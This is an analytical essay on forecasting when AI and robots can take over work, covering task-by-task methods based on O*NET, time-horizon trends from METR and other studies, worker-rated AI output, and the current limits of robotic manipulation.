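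Both questions also require a single unified system. A company might have one model that converses perfectly and another that assembles kits, and see no commercial reason to merge them. The earlier date also depends on performance at an Atari game from the 1980s, which few developers have much reason to train a general model to play.

The later question still limits the robotics date, because a system can't meet all the criteria without meeting the robotics one. Forecasters who give the whole list a 50% chance by October 2032 must, to be consistent, give the model car at least a 50% chance by then. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus' estimates have fallen from about 50 years to about five, even for questions with a robotics requirement. However, building one model car tests only capability, so someone could accept the 2032 date and still expect robots to take decades to become reliable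 and cheap.

Setting these milestones side by side shows how little the amount of physical work explains the order of the dates:

| Milestone | Physical work required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, July 2026) | None | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus, July 2026) | Assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| HLMI (AI Impacts, December 2024) | All of it, read literally | 2042 |
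| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026) | None | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| FAOL (AI Impacts, December 2024) | All of it | 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date for a milestone with no physical work than AI Impacts' respondents gave for one that includes every task, even though the experts answered more than a year later. But these were different people answering different questions. To learn how much physical work adds to a forecast, one has to ask the same people about both kinds of task or estimate the two separately.

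### Sorting an occupation's tasks

Forecasting task by task requires a list of tasks. Most researchers start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which Epoch AI also used to estimate how much work people could do from home. O*NET divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks, or about 18 each. Workers in each occupation rate each task's importance on a five-point scale and report how often they do it, from hourly to once a year or less. A task is *core* if at least 67% of workers consider it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more. The rest are *supplemental*.

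A forecaster picks the occupations that AI would have to replace to reach the milestone, lists their tasks, and labels each one as information-intensive, physical or mixed. For a milestone as broad as self-sufficient AI, the list covers much of the industrial economy. The table below sorts nine of the tasks that O*NET lists for massage therapists, with their wording shortened.

| Task | Kind | Reason |
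|---|---|---|
| Keep treatment records | Information-intensive | Text in, text out |
| Refer clients to other therapists | Information-intensive | A message is enough |
| Discuss medical history and pain | Information-intensive | A video call would do |
| Propose a treatment plan | Information-intensive | Examination findings can arrive as notes |
| Assess muscles, joints and range of motion | Mixed | Someone has to feel the tissue before anyone can interpret it |
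| Teach stretches and posture | Mixed | Explaining works on a screen, but correcting a client by hand doesn't |
| Massage and knead muscles | Physical | Requires contact |
| Blend oils and apply them to the skin | Physical | Requires contact |
| Use heat lamps, wet compresses and ice | Physical | Requires handling equipment and positioning it on the client |

Several of these labels are debatable. A therapist who has just felt a stiff shoulder may plan the treatment while still working on it, and a planner who sees only the notes could do worse. The mixed tasks are easier to date if the forecaster splits them into parts. For the assessment, the forecaster would ask when a machine could examine a shoulder by touch and, separately, when it could interpret the results.

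The list also doesn't account for clients who simply prefer a human masseur. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL exclude that preference, but anyone forecasting how many massage therapists will have jobs in 2040 has to consider it.

O*NET records the work that people do now. It leaves out tasks that machines have already taken over and tasks that don't exist yet, such as repairing the robots that would replace therapists. For a milestone that rules out all human labour, the forecaster has to add those tasks to the list.

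### Counting tasks or counting hours

Four of the nine tasks in the table are information-intensive, but they may not take up four-ninths of working time. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares shares of tasks and time for massage therapists. A common method counts each core task as 1 and each supplemental task as 0.5. By that method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, including keeping records and drawing up treatment plans, are exposed to language models, meaning that the models could save substantial time on them. The paper estimates that the exposed tasks take up only 16% of working time, which is 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week rather than 17.6.

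O*NET's ratings can't replace an estimate of the time workers spend on each task. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, but they surely spend far longer cutting hair. Frequency alone doesn't measure time either, because answering a phone call and analysing a dataset each count as one occurrence.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues infer the missing number, how long a task takes each time, from two constraints. First, frequency multiplied by duration, added up over all of an occupation's tasks, must equal a working day. Second, the durations must fit a language model's answers about which of two tasks takes longer. They find durations that satisfy both using a linear program, a standard method for problems with many such constraints.

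As a simplified example, suppose a therapist spends an eight-hour day only on giving five massages and writing five sets of notes. One massage and one set of notes must together take 96 minutes. If a massage takes longer than the notes, it lasts between 48 and 96 minutes, so massage fills between half and all of the day. Real occupations have more tasks and therefore more comparisons, which narrow the range, but the result still depends on the language model's ranking. The researchers checked their estimates against data from workers in several occupations. They also had to assume that a task's frequency is unrelated to its duration.

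Across the economy, weighting by time lowers the measured exposure of most occupations and raises it for the most exposed ones. It also replaces 11 of the top 25, moving clerical jobs down the ranking and analytical jobs up.

Whether a forecaster should weight tasks by the time people spend on them depends on the milestone. Time is the right weight for "AI can do half of all working hours". HLMI and FAOL need no weights, because a single task that machines can't do, however few hours people spend on it, is enough to delay either milestone.

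### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

O*NET's tasks often combine several smaller ones. For example, one task listed for tax preparers, preparing returns for individuals or small businesses, involves gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, checking the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had a language model split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task, and estimate each subtask's share of the task's time. Three other models then rated what AI could do with each subtask.

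For comparison, the researchers also scored each task as a whole. The two methods ranked tasks similarly, but the whole-task scores were coarser and matched workers' reported use of AI slightly less well. They were also lower, so a forecaster who scores whole tasks will tend to conclude that the same AI can do less on the same tasks.

The right method depends on the purpose. Suppose AI could do everything in a tax return except authorise it, which takes 5% of the time. Adding up the subtasks gives 95%, a fair measure of how much work AI could take over. But a firm that wants no human tax preparers needs to know whether AI could complete the whole task, and it couldn't. The subtask total can also overstate AI's ability because it ignores how errors accumulate. If AI succeeds at each of five parts 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes the whole task only 59% of the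 time.

Splitting tasks into subtasks also shows why a person is still needed. Dominski and colleagues had the models judge whether people keep an advantage on a subtask because of physical presence, interpersonal trust, legal or institutional authority, or expert judgement that is hard to put into words. Only physical presence concerns robotics. A forecaster who counts everything software can't finish as physical work will add delays caused by tax law or clients' trust to the robotics lag.

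### Who does the rating

Because there are nearly 100,000 subtasks to rate, researchers now usually have language models rate them. This works better for ranking tasks than for measuring how much AI can do. In Dominski and colleagues' study, scores from any two of the three models had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 across tasks, but the models' average scores differed considerably. OpenAI's model gave the highest scores for the machine learning that preceded chatbots and the lowest for today's AI agents, while Anthropic's model did the reverse.

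This is a problem for forecasting, which often depends on the level. A change of rater probably wouldn't alter the finding that roofing is less exposed than bookkeeping, but it could alter the estimate that AI can now do 45% of the average job. One remedy is to have experienced workers judge what AI actually produces, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did for more than 6,000 text-based tasks. There is no equally simple way to have thousands of workers judge a robot's attempts at their jobs.

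### Measures of exposure to robots

For physical tasks, researchers have mostly relied on records of older machines, such as robot patents and counts of installed industrial robots. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) instead try to measure which jobs would be affected if robots gained the abilities developers are now working towards. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing touch, from 78 academic, industry and government documents. A language model then scored how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as manual dexterity or oral expression.

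An ability's score is the sum of its 16 ratings, each between 0 and 1. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the abilities it uses, with each score weighted by the ability's importance to the job and the level the job requires. For example, suppose a job uses only manual dexterity, which scores 10, and oral expression, which scores 3. If dexterity has four times the weight, the job's exposure is (4 × 10 + 3)/5, or 8.6. The researchers then rescale the results to show how far each of 774 occupations is from the average.

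Pile-driver operators were the most exposed to robotics, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. College foreign language teachers were the least exposed, just below political science teachers and telemarketers. When the researchers grouped occupations into 22 families, the ranking was almost the reverse of an earlier ranking by exposure to language models, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction and mining jobs were the most exposed to robotics and the least exposed to AI software. This supports treating information-intensive and physical tasks separately, although the method partly produces this result because robot capabilities relate to physical abilities.

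The index includes no estimate of when any of this could happen. Hand sewing ranks third even though robots have great difficulty handling cloth, because a high score means only that the job uses abilities related to what robots are meant to do. Sartor and colleagues leave out whether today's robots are good enough, what they cost, whether they are safe, and whether anyone would adopt them. They describe the index as an upper bound and advise using it only to rank occupations. They also estimate that 18% of US workers are in industries with high exposure to robotics, but "high" means well above the industry average, so the figure is not the share of workers robots could replace.

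A more important omission for forecasting is that the index adds capabilities together, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once. A roofing robot has to climb, keep its balance, grip shingles and use a nail gun, and it can't finish the roof if it lacks any one of these. Dropping any one capability from the index barely changes the researchers' ranking, even though a robot without that capability could be unable to do the job. Dropping all four manipulation capabilities changes the ranking substantially.

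Sartor and colleagues describe another 2026 index, by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, that comes closer to measuring readiness. It scores whether already demonstrated robots could do each physical task in O*NET. Repeating the scoring every year could produce a trend to extrapolate, but a demonstration is still evidence only of capability.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) does take cost into account. It used a language model to classify whether current technology could economically take over a meaningful share of each of 18,797 tasks, separately for 124 economies. The model also labelled the main technology involved, with physical machinery as one option. Machinery is the main technology for about 25% of the tasks classified as exposed to automation in high-income countries, compared with about 5% in low-income countries. The estimates for manufacturing correlate with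 how many industrial robots countries actually use, which gives some support to the model's classifications. But each task gets only one main technology, so the classification leaves out either the information part or the physical part of a mixed task.

Whether a task counts as exposed often depends on the country. In low-income economies, 43% of all task classifications change from exposed to not exposed when local conditions are used instead of US ones, compared with 7% in high-income economies. A milestone such as HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, therefore has to be defined for a particular place as well as a list of tasks. A robot that costs $15 an hour to run would be cheaper than a warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour, but not one who earns $3.

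## Forecasting information-intensive tasks

METR's 12-hour time horizon for early 2026 comes mostly from software tasks. It is part of a trend that makes information-intensive tasks look like the easier part of a task-by-task forecast, but applying the 12-hour figure to an expense claim or a legal memo assumes that AI reaches the same level across all information work at about the same time. If it doesn't, the forecaster needs to know how far each kind of work lags behind software and whether the lag is growing.

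### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compared nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new tests and relied on public scores, often a single percentage per model. To fit a horizon, METR needs to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which a single percentage can't show. Where a benchmark reported results by difficulty, METR estimated the decline from those. For the other benchmarks, it assumed the average decline on its own software tasks, where each doubling of length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon that reproduced the model's overall score.

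Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people two minutes and the other half take eight minutes. A model that scores 50% gets a horizon of four minutes, and one that scores 70% gets about 11.5 minutes. A model that scores 90% gets a horizon of an hour, although no task takes longer than eight minutes. METR warns that this method can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task.

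In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, maths contests and programming problems. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates a desktop or website as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use was about two years behind.

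The slowest series was Tesla's self-driving software, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Driving is a physical task, but METR included it for comparison. It converted the distances between driver interventions into minutes and multiplied the average by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If failures come at a constant rate and the average gap is 60 minutes, the car has a 50% chance of driving 42 minutes without an intervention. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data.

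METR decided that a time horizon made little sense for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. METR left out any benchmark on which, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

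METR also acknowledges that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers and nurses. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so companies can easily train models on them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Wei's proposed rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. If that is right, AI improves fastest in the fields with good benchmarks, and a forecaster who averages over those fields will be too optimistic about the rest.

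### Newer evidence on computer use

Writers in 2026 were still quoting the ratio of 40 to 100, but there is now enough data to check it roughly. Much of it comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that take people about two minutes. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) reported a best score of 42.5% and expected more than 85% by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version by June 2026, so his forecast was about right on the score but roughly half a year early.

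XLANG Lab and its collaborators then built a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. An attempt cost about $72 on average, or around $350 per completed task.

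The two scores imply similar time horizons. If success rates fall with task length as METR assumes, and every task is treated as having the median length, 83.5% on two-minute tasks implies a horizon of 13 minutes and 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies 20 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, is 12 hours, which is 36 to 55 times as long. The gap therefore seems about as wide as it was in 2025, which suggests that computer use has improved at close to the same pace as software.

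If the horizon was about two minutes in March 2025, it has since doubled roughly every five months. At that pace it would reach a working month in the first half of 2030, two to three and a half years after the dates METR's trends give for software. This is a crude estimate from two percentages, but it is better than assuming the software date applies to office work done through a screen.

Task length also predicts difficulty less well for computer use than for software. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. One short task includes a pop-up window that keeps moving, so the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks on it. The researchers conclude that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. However, fewer than a third of their tasks take people less than an hour, so the evidence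 about short tasks is limited.

There are few horizon estimates for other kinds of information work because, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, few benchmarks record how long people take. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons from 43 benchmarks for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The horizon doubled every 246 days in maths and science and every 387 days in language and reasoning. If those rates held for three years, the ratio between the two horizons would triple, but the paper describes its estimates as highly noisy.

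### Experienced workers rate AI's output

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied tasks from ordinary jobs, starting with the list in O*NET. They had GPT-4 discard tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time. This removed more than a third of the list, including purely physical work. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of the remaining tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete the task. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

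The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it, where 7 or more meant the manager could use it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that standard and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most of the tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

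The researchers asked whether automation arrives as a "crashing wave" or a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, so each improvement takes models from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. In a rising tide, success depends little on length and improves on tasks of all lengths at once. The researchers' data look like a rising tide, because newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, although larger models had their biggest advantage on short ones.

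Differences between kinds of work were modest. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks involved things like written instructions, not the repairs themselves. That gap equals about two years of progress at the rate the best models were improving. Task length had no detectable effect on success in roughly half of the 22 job families.

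### Two speeds from the same data

Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend for software. They also report that failures take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures come from one equation, fitted to the best models of each period:

log-odds of success = constant + 0.411 × years − 0.308 × log₁₀(task length)

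The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% success rate is 0, 60% is 0.41 and 80% is 1.39. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds by 0.308 × 0.301, or 0.093. A year of progress raises them by 0.411, so offsetting a doubling takes 0.093/0.411 years, or 2.7 months. Going from 60% to 80% success requires an increase of 0.98 in the log-odds, which takes 2.4 years.

The length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate grows so quickly because success barely depends on task length. Nine months of progress offset a tenfold increase in length, so if a model can do 60% of 1.5-hour tasks, a model nine months later can do 60% of 15-hour tasks. But over the same nine months, success on the 1.5-hour tasks rises only from 60% to 67%.

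On METR's software tasks the decline is much steeper, at 0.6 per doubling. With a doubling time of four months, the log-odds rise by 1.8 a year, more than four times as fast as in the MIT data:

| Measure of progress | Text-based work tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time for task length to double at the same success rate | 2.7 months | 4 months |
| Success a year later on tasks that start at 60% | 69% | 90% |
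| Time to cut failures from 40% to 20% | 2.4 years | 6.5 months |

AI is improving faster at ordinary text work than at software when measured by the length of tasks it can complete, but much more slowly when measured by how often it succeeds. The two measures still differ when raters apply a higher standard. If only answers better than an average worker's count, task length doubles every 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

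Mertens and colleagues rightly prefer the success rate as a measure of the speed of progress. When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, even a small improvement greatly extends the time horizon, so the doubling time can be very short while almost no additional work is automated. In their data, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.1, so under METR's rule for excluding benchmarks, these tasks would not be given a time horizon.

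It is less clear why the decline is so gentle. The researchers re-estimated the decline using Kwa and colleagues' data and got 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times the 0.27 they found across all their own models. Leaving out the shortest software tasks hardly changed this. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the best explanation is that their tasks are more varied and have less clear-cut answers than software tasks.

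The study's design may also contribute. Errors accumulate over a long series of steps, but a prompt that contains all the relevant information and asks for at most 700 words removes many of those steps, since the model doesn't have to open files, keep track of changes or talk to anyone. On OSWorld 2.0, where agents have to carry out the steps, no model in the plot of results by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes. A forecaster should therefore use the MIT results for questions and written answers, and be wary of applying them to whole projects.

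### Choosing a success rate

A milestone such as "AI can do a week's work" is incomplete without a success rate, and for text-based tasks the rate matters far more than the length. Extending the MIT equation gives these years for answers that a manager could use as they are:

| Success rate required | 1.5-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2026 | 2027 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2029 |
| 95% | 2030 | 2031 |
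| 99% | 2034 | 2035 |

Making the tasks 27 times longer delays the forecast date by about 13 months, while raising the required success rate from 80% to 99% delays it by nearly eight years. Someone who says AI will handle most office writing by 2027 and someone who says 2034 may agree about the trend but have different standards in mind.

In software, going from 50% to 80% success takes only about nine months at a four-month doubling time, compared with 3.4 years for the text-based tasks. But longer tasks still add a substantial delay. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted two trends to METR's data and projected that AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks between September 2028 and August 2030, and on year-long tasks 16 to 24 months after that.

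The evidence is also weakest for high success rates. When Ho extended METR's curve to 99%, an hour-long horizon shrank to less than a minute, but METR has too little data on such rates for this result to be reliable. Mertens and colleagues likewise warn that the choice of curve matters most near 100%, although an alternative curve gave them similar projections. They see their forecast as a fast scenario, because spending on computing power may stop growing so quickly and better algorithms may become harder to find. If so, the years in the table are more likely to be too early than too late.

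The forecast is easy to test. The newest model in the study came out in August 2025, and the equation predicts that the best models of late 2026 will succeed on about 80% of 1.5-hour tasks. If workers rated those models and found a success rate of 75% or 90% instead, the forecast's later dates would have to move by years.

### Why finishing tasks doesn't finish a job

Even a correct date for every task on the list might not tell us when AI can do the job. Ho asked in 2025 why people still wrote their own emails when AI could supposedly do hour-long tasks. He pointed to differences between fields and to low success rates. He also went through emails he had received and found that AI often lacked something the sender knew, such as what two people had said to each other in person or which opportunities the sender cared about. Giving AI that knowledge might mean recording conversations, which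 raises privacy and security problems that improving AI's writing doesn't solve.

The MIT study deliberately leaves out this problem by supplying the information in its prompts. The researchers acknowledge this and add that firms may not find it worthwhile to connect AI to their own records and systems.

Data on how people use AI have the opposite bias. Anthropic (2026) estimated how success varies with task length in conversations with its Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's horizon for that model is about two hours. Success fell to 50% for tasks of around 3.5 hours when businesses used Claude through their own software, and for tasks of around 19 hours in the Claude app. Users of the app can split up a task and correct mistakes along the way, and they tend to bring tasks they expect to work. Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. The 19-hour figure therefore measures a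 person and an AI system working together on selected tasks, and is little help in dating a milestone that requires AI to work alone.

Anthropic also found that success rates change which jobs seem most affected. When it considered how often Claude succeeds and how much of the working day each task fills, instead of only the share of tasks for which people use Claude, data entry keyers and radiologists ranked higher, while software developers and teachers ranked lower.

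Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) tried something more direct. One of its researchers gave AI three pieces of real work and then forecast when it would succeed at the first attempt:

| Task | Result in early 2026 | 10% chance or less | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but many of the model's predictions were wrong | 10% by end of 2026 | Late 2027 |
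| Write a newsletter article from survey data | Too many small errors to be worth fixing, even after about 40 comments | 5% by end of 2026 | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Most of the text arrived on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% by end of 2026 | Mid-2028 |

The researcher found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to master writing later. The website would take a person several days, and its forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizons for software tasks. The article's forecast relies on judgement because there was no such trend for writing. Writing is also hard to score, and companies have less reason to work on it because US software engineers earn about nine times as much in total as US writers, by the researcher's figures for jobs and median pay.

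The forecast for the website assumed that METR's horizon would double twice during 2026, from about six hours to about a day. The first doubling had already happened by February, with Claude Opus 4.6. This is some reason to move the website's forecast earlier, but not the article's.

The forecast dates for all three tasks fall no later than early 2029, but the researcher expects to keep the job for a handful of years after that. The three tasks are only part of the job, and people move on to other work when AI takes over some of what they do. For example, if Claude became better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing podcast questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

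A forecast based on a list of today's tasks therefore dates the worker's replacement too early. The list is hard to complete in advance because people often discover the next obstacle only when they reach it. The researcher's allowance of a few extra years is a guess, but it is more honest than assuming that no new obstacles will appear.

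## Forecasting physical tasks

A forecast for physical tasks needs one date for when robots can do the work reliably enough to be worth using and another for when enough of them are doing it to reach the milestone. Once software can write a good newsletter article, its owner can run a thousand copies the same afternoon, but every additional robot that can replace a seized pump has to be manufactured and installed. The *build-out* is the time it takes to manufacture and install enough robots to reach the milestone. Forecasters know much more about the build-out than about the capability. They can count factories and parts and look up how fast companies have raised production before, but nobody has a long record of what robots can do with their hands.

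### Moravec's paradox

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads, but they didn't match people at picking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. This contrast is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He explained it by saying that evolution has had far longer to improve our seeing and grasping than our algebra, so engineers have more to catch up with.

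Epoch AI finds this explanation incomplete because basic communication is also an ancient skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Its revised version adds that being better at the skill must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. Good physical coordination helps an animal regardless of its neighbours' abilities, but communicating well helps little if its neighbours communicate badly.

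The human genome is too small to store physical skills directly. Epoch AI estimates that it holds about 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. The genome can specify only how the brain is laid out and how it learns, so each child still has to learn to tie a shoelace. If this is right, people have a very good method for learning movement, and a body full of sensors to go with it.

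Differences in human ability suggest a rough way to rank tasks. People differ enormously in mathematical ability and very little in their ability to pick up a cup. Epoch AI treats a wide gap between typical and outstanding performers as a sign that evolution has done little to optimise a skill, and so that AI will master it early. It expects AI to master software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs need little dexterity. Epoch AI's essay is openly speculative and gives an order but no dates.

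Another, simpler explanation is that people have written an enormous amount of text but recorded almost nothing about the forces their fingers apply. The forecast depends on which explanation matters more. If the main problem is missing data, companies can solve it within years by paying to collect more. But if robots need a learning method as good as the brain's, someone has to invent it, and it is hard to predict when that will happen.

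### What robots could do in early 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated 14 tasks for Epoch AI. They considered robots of any shape, but only those that act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots because they repeat a programmed routine. For each task, they looked at how often the best robot succeeds, how its speed compares with a person's, what it costs and what limits its operation. They also looked for *transfer*, a robot's ability to cope with objects and places not in its training.

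| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the abilities shown, with reasonable reliability | Handling parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
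| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills shown, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks in the review are in real use, compared with one of the eleven that involve handling objects. Robots already survey the seabed on their own, but none in the review had lifted a bag out of a kitchen bin and tied it. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation can succeed despite small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

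Warehouse picking is the one handling task in production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told the reviewers that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. Vulcan can barely move from its spot and works in an area without people, so Amazon has arranged the building to suit it.

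Elsewhere, robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But those hours make up for the slowness only at the faster end of the range. Over a seven-day week, a robot that takes three times as long as a person does about 47 hours' worth of human work, more than a full-time employee, while one that takes ten times as long does 14. Speed matters less in a home, since nobody has to stand by while the robot does the laundry.

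The review probably makes robots look somewhat better than they are, because much of its evidence comes from companies' own videos and claims, and the reviewers chose tasks for which demonstrations existed. By contrast, Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

### What holds robots back

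Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new tasks and places the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, the makers have trained the robot for one task in one place. The company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox, but the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Transfer is more advanced in laundry, where another of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in.

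Understanding AI (2026) describes how poor transfer affects a business. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot says its newer installations are twice as fast, but it had to retrain the robot for every product the warehouse added. Engineers have already used conventional machines to automate most tasks that justify this much effort, so the remaining market is for robots that require less effort.

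Reliability also drops quickly as objects become less uniform. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without human help, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, told the newspaper that they are nowhere near as sensitive as human hands, which can find a single grain of sand by touch.

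Robot hands also wear out. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends every five seconds for 20 hours a day reaches that number in less than four years.

Task length is another limit. Understanding AI found that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours. Physical Intelligence's latest model has a memory of about 15 minutes. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, isn't worried, because he expects general-purpose AI companies to supply the planning and robotics companies to supply skills that last five to ten minutes. Understanding AI doubts that planning and skills separate so neatly, since people often change the plan because of what they discover while working, as when a mechanic finds a cracked bracket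 behind a pump.

Errors also accumulate over long physical tasks, as they do in office work. A robot that handles each dish correctly 99% of the time but can't recover from a mistake finishes 50 dishes only about 61% of the time.

### Scarce data and unused computing power

Most robots learn manipulation by imitation. A person steers the robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a fellow roboticist and former colleague, on this method's weaknesses. The person steering usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and has no sense of touch through them. The recordings therefore lack much of the sensation and finger control that people use when they handle objects.

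Recordings of physical tasks for training robots are expensive to make. Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful attempts, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. According to the Hindustan Times, the San Francisco start-up Asimov pays people to wear sensors during their working day, and the Shanghai company AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store. One robotics executive estimates that 10,000 robots in use would gather training data much faster than YouTube gains videos, but someone would first have to buy that many robots.

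Epoch AI has measured how much computing power goes into training robotic manipulation models. It collected 26 models that had worked on real robots and fitted a trend to the 14 that ranked among the largest of their time. By August 2025, this trend was at about 1% of the trend for frontier AI models. Individual models were often further behind. The largest manipulation model of 2025 in the data was trained with 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, 0.3% of the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

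Even these figures overstate the computing used for robot training, because they include what was used to train the language and image models that many robot models are built on. The most Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about 10²³ operations, or 0.02% of Grok 4's total.

Cost alone can't explain the gap, because several of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also train much larger models. Epoch AI thinks these companies lack the data, and perhaps the hardware, to make good use of more computing. In support, it estimates that a human brain has done the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30, a range that includes the totals for the leading manipulation models.

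The gap is a reason to allow for sudden progress. Training compute for the leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to mid-2025, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take about three years. If the data problem eased, a large AI company could achieve that increase in a single training run. These figures are more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

### There is no time horizon for hands

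Robotic manipulation has no long-run data series comparable to METR's time horizon for software. One reason is that testing takes more work than in software, where a benchmark can run the same task a thousand times overnight. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that each robotics trial needs either a large simulation or a real robot and someone to put everything back afterwards.

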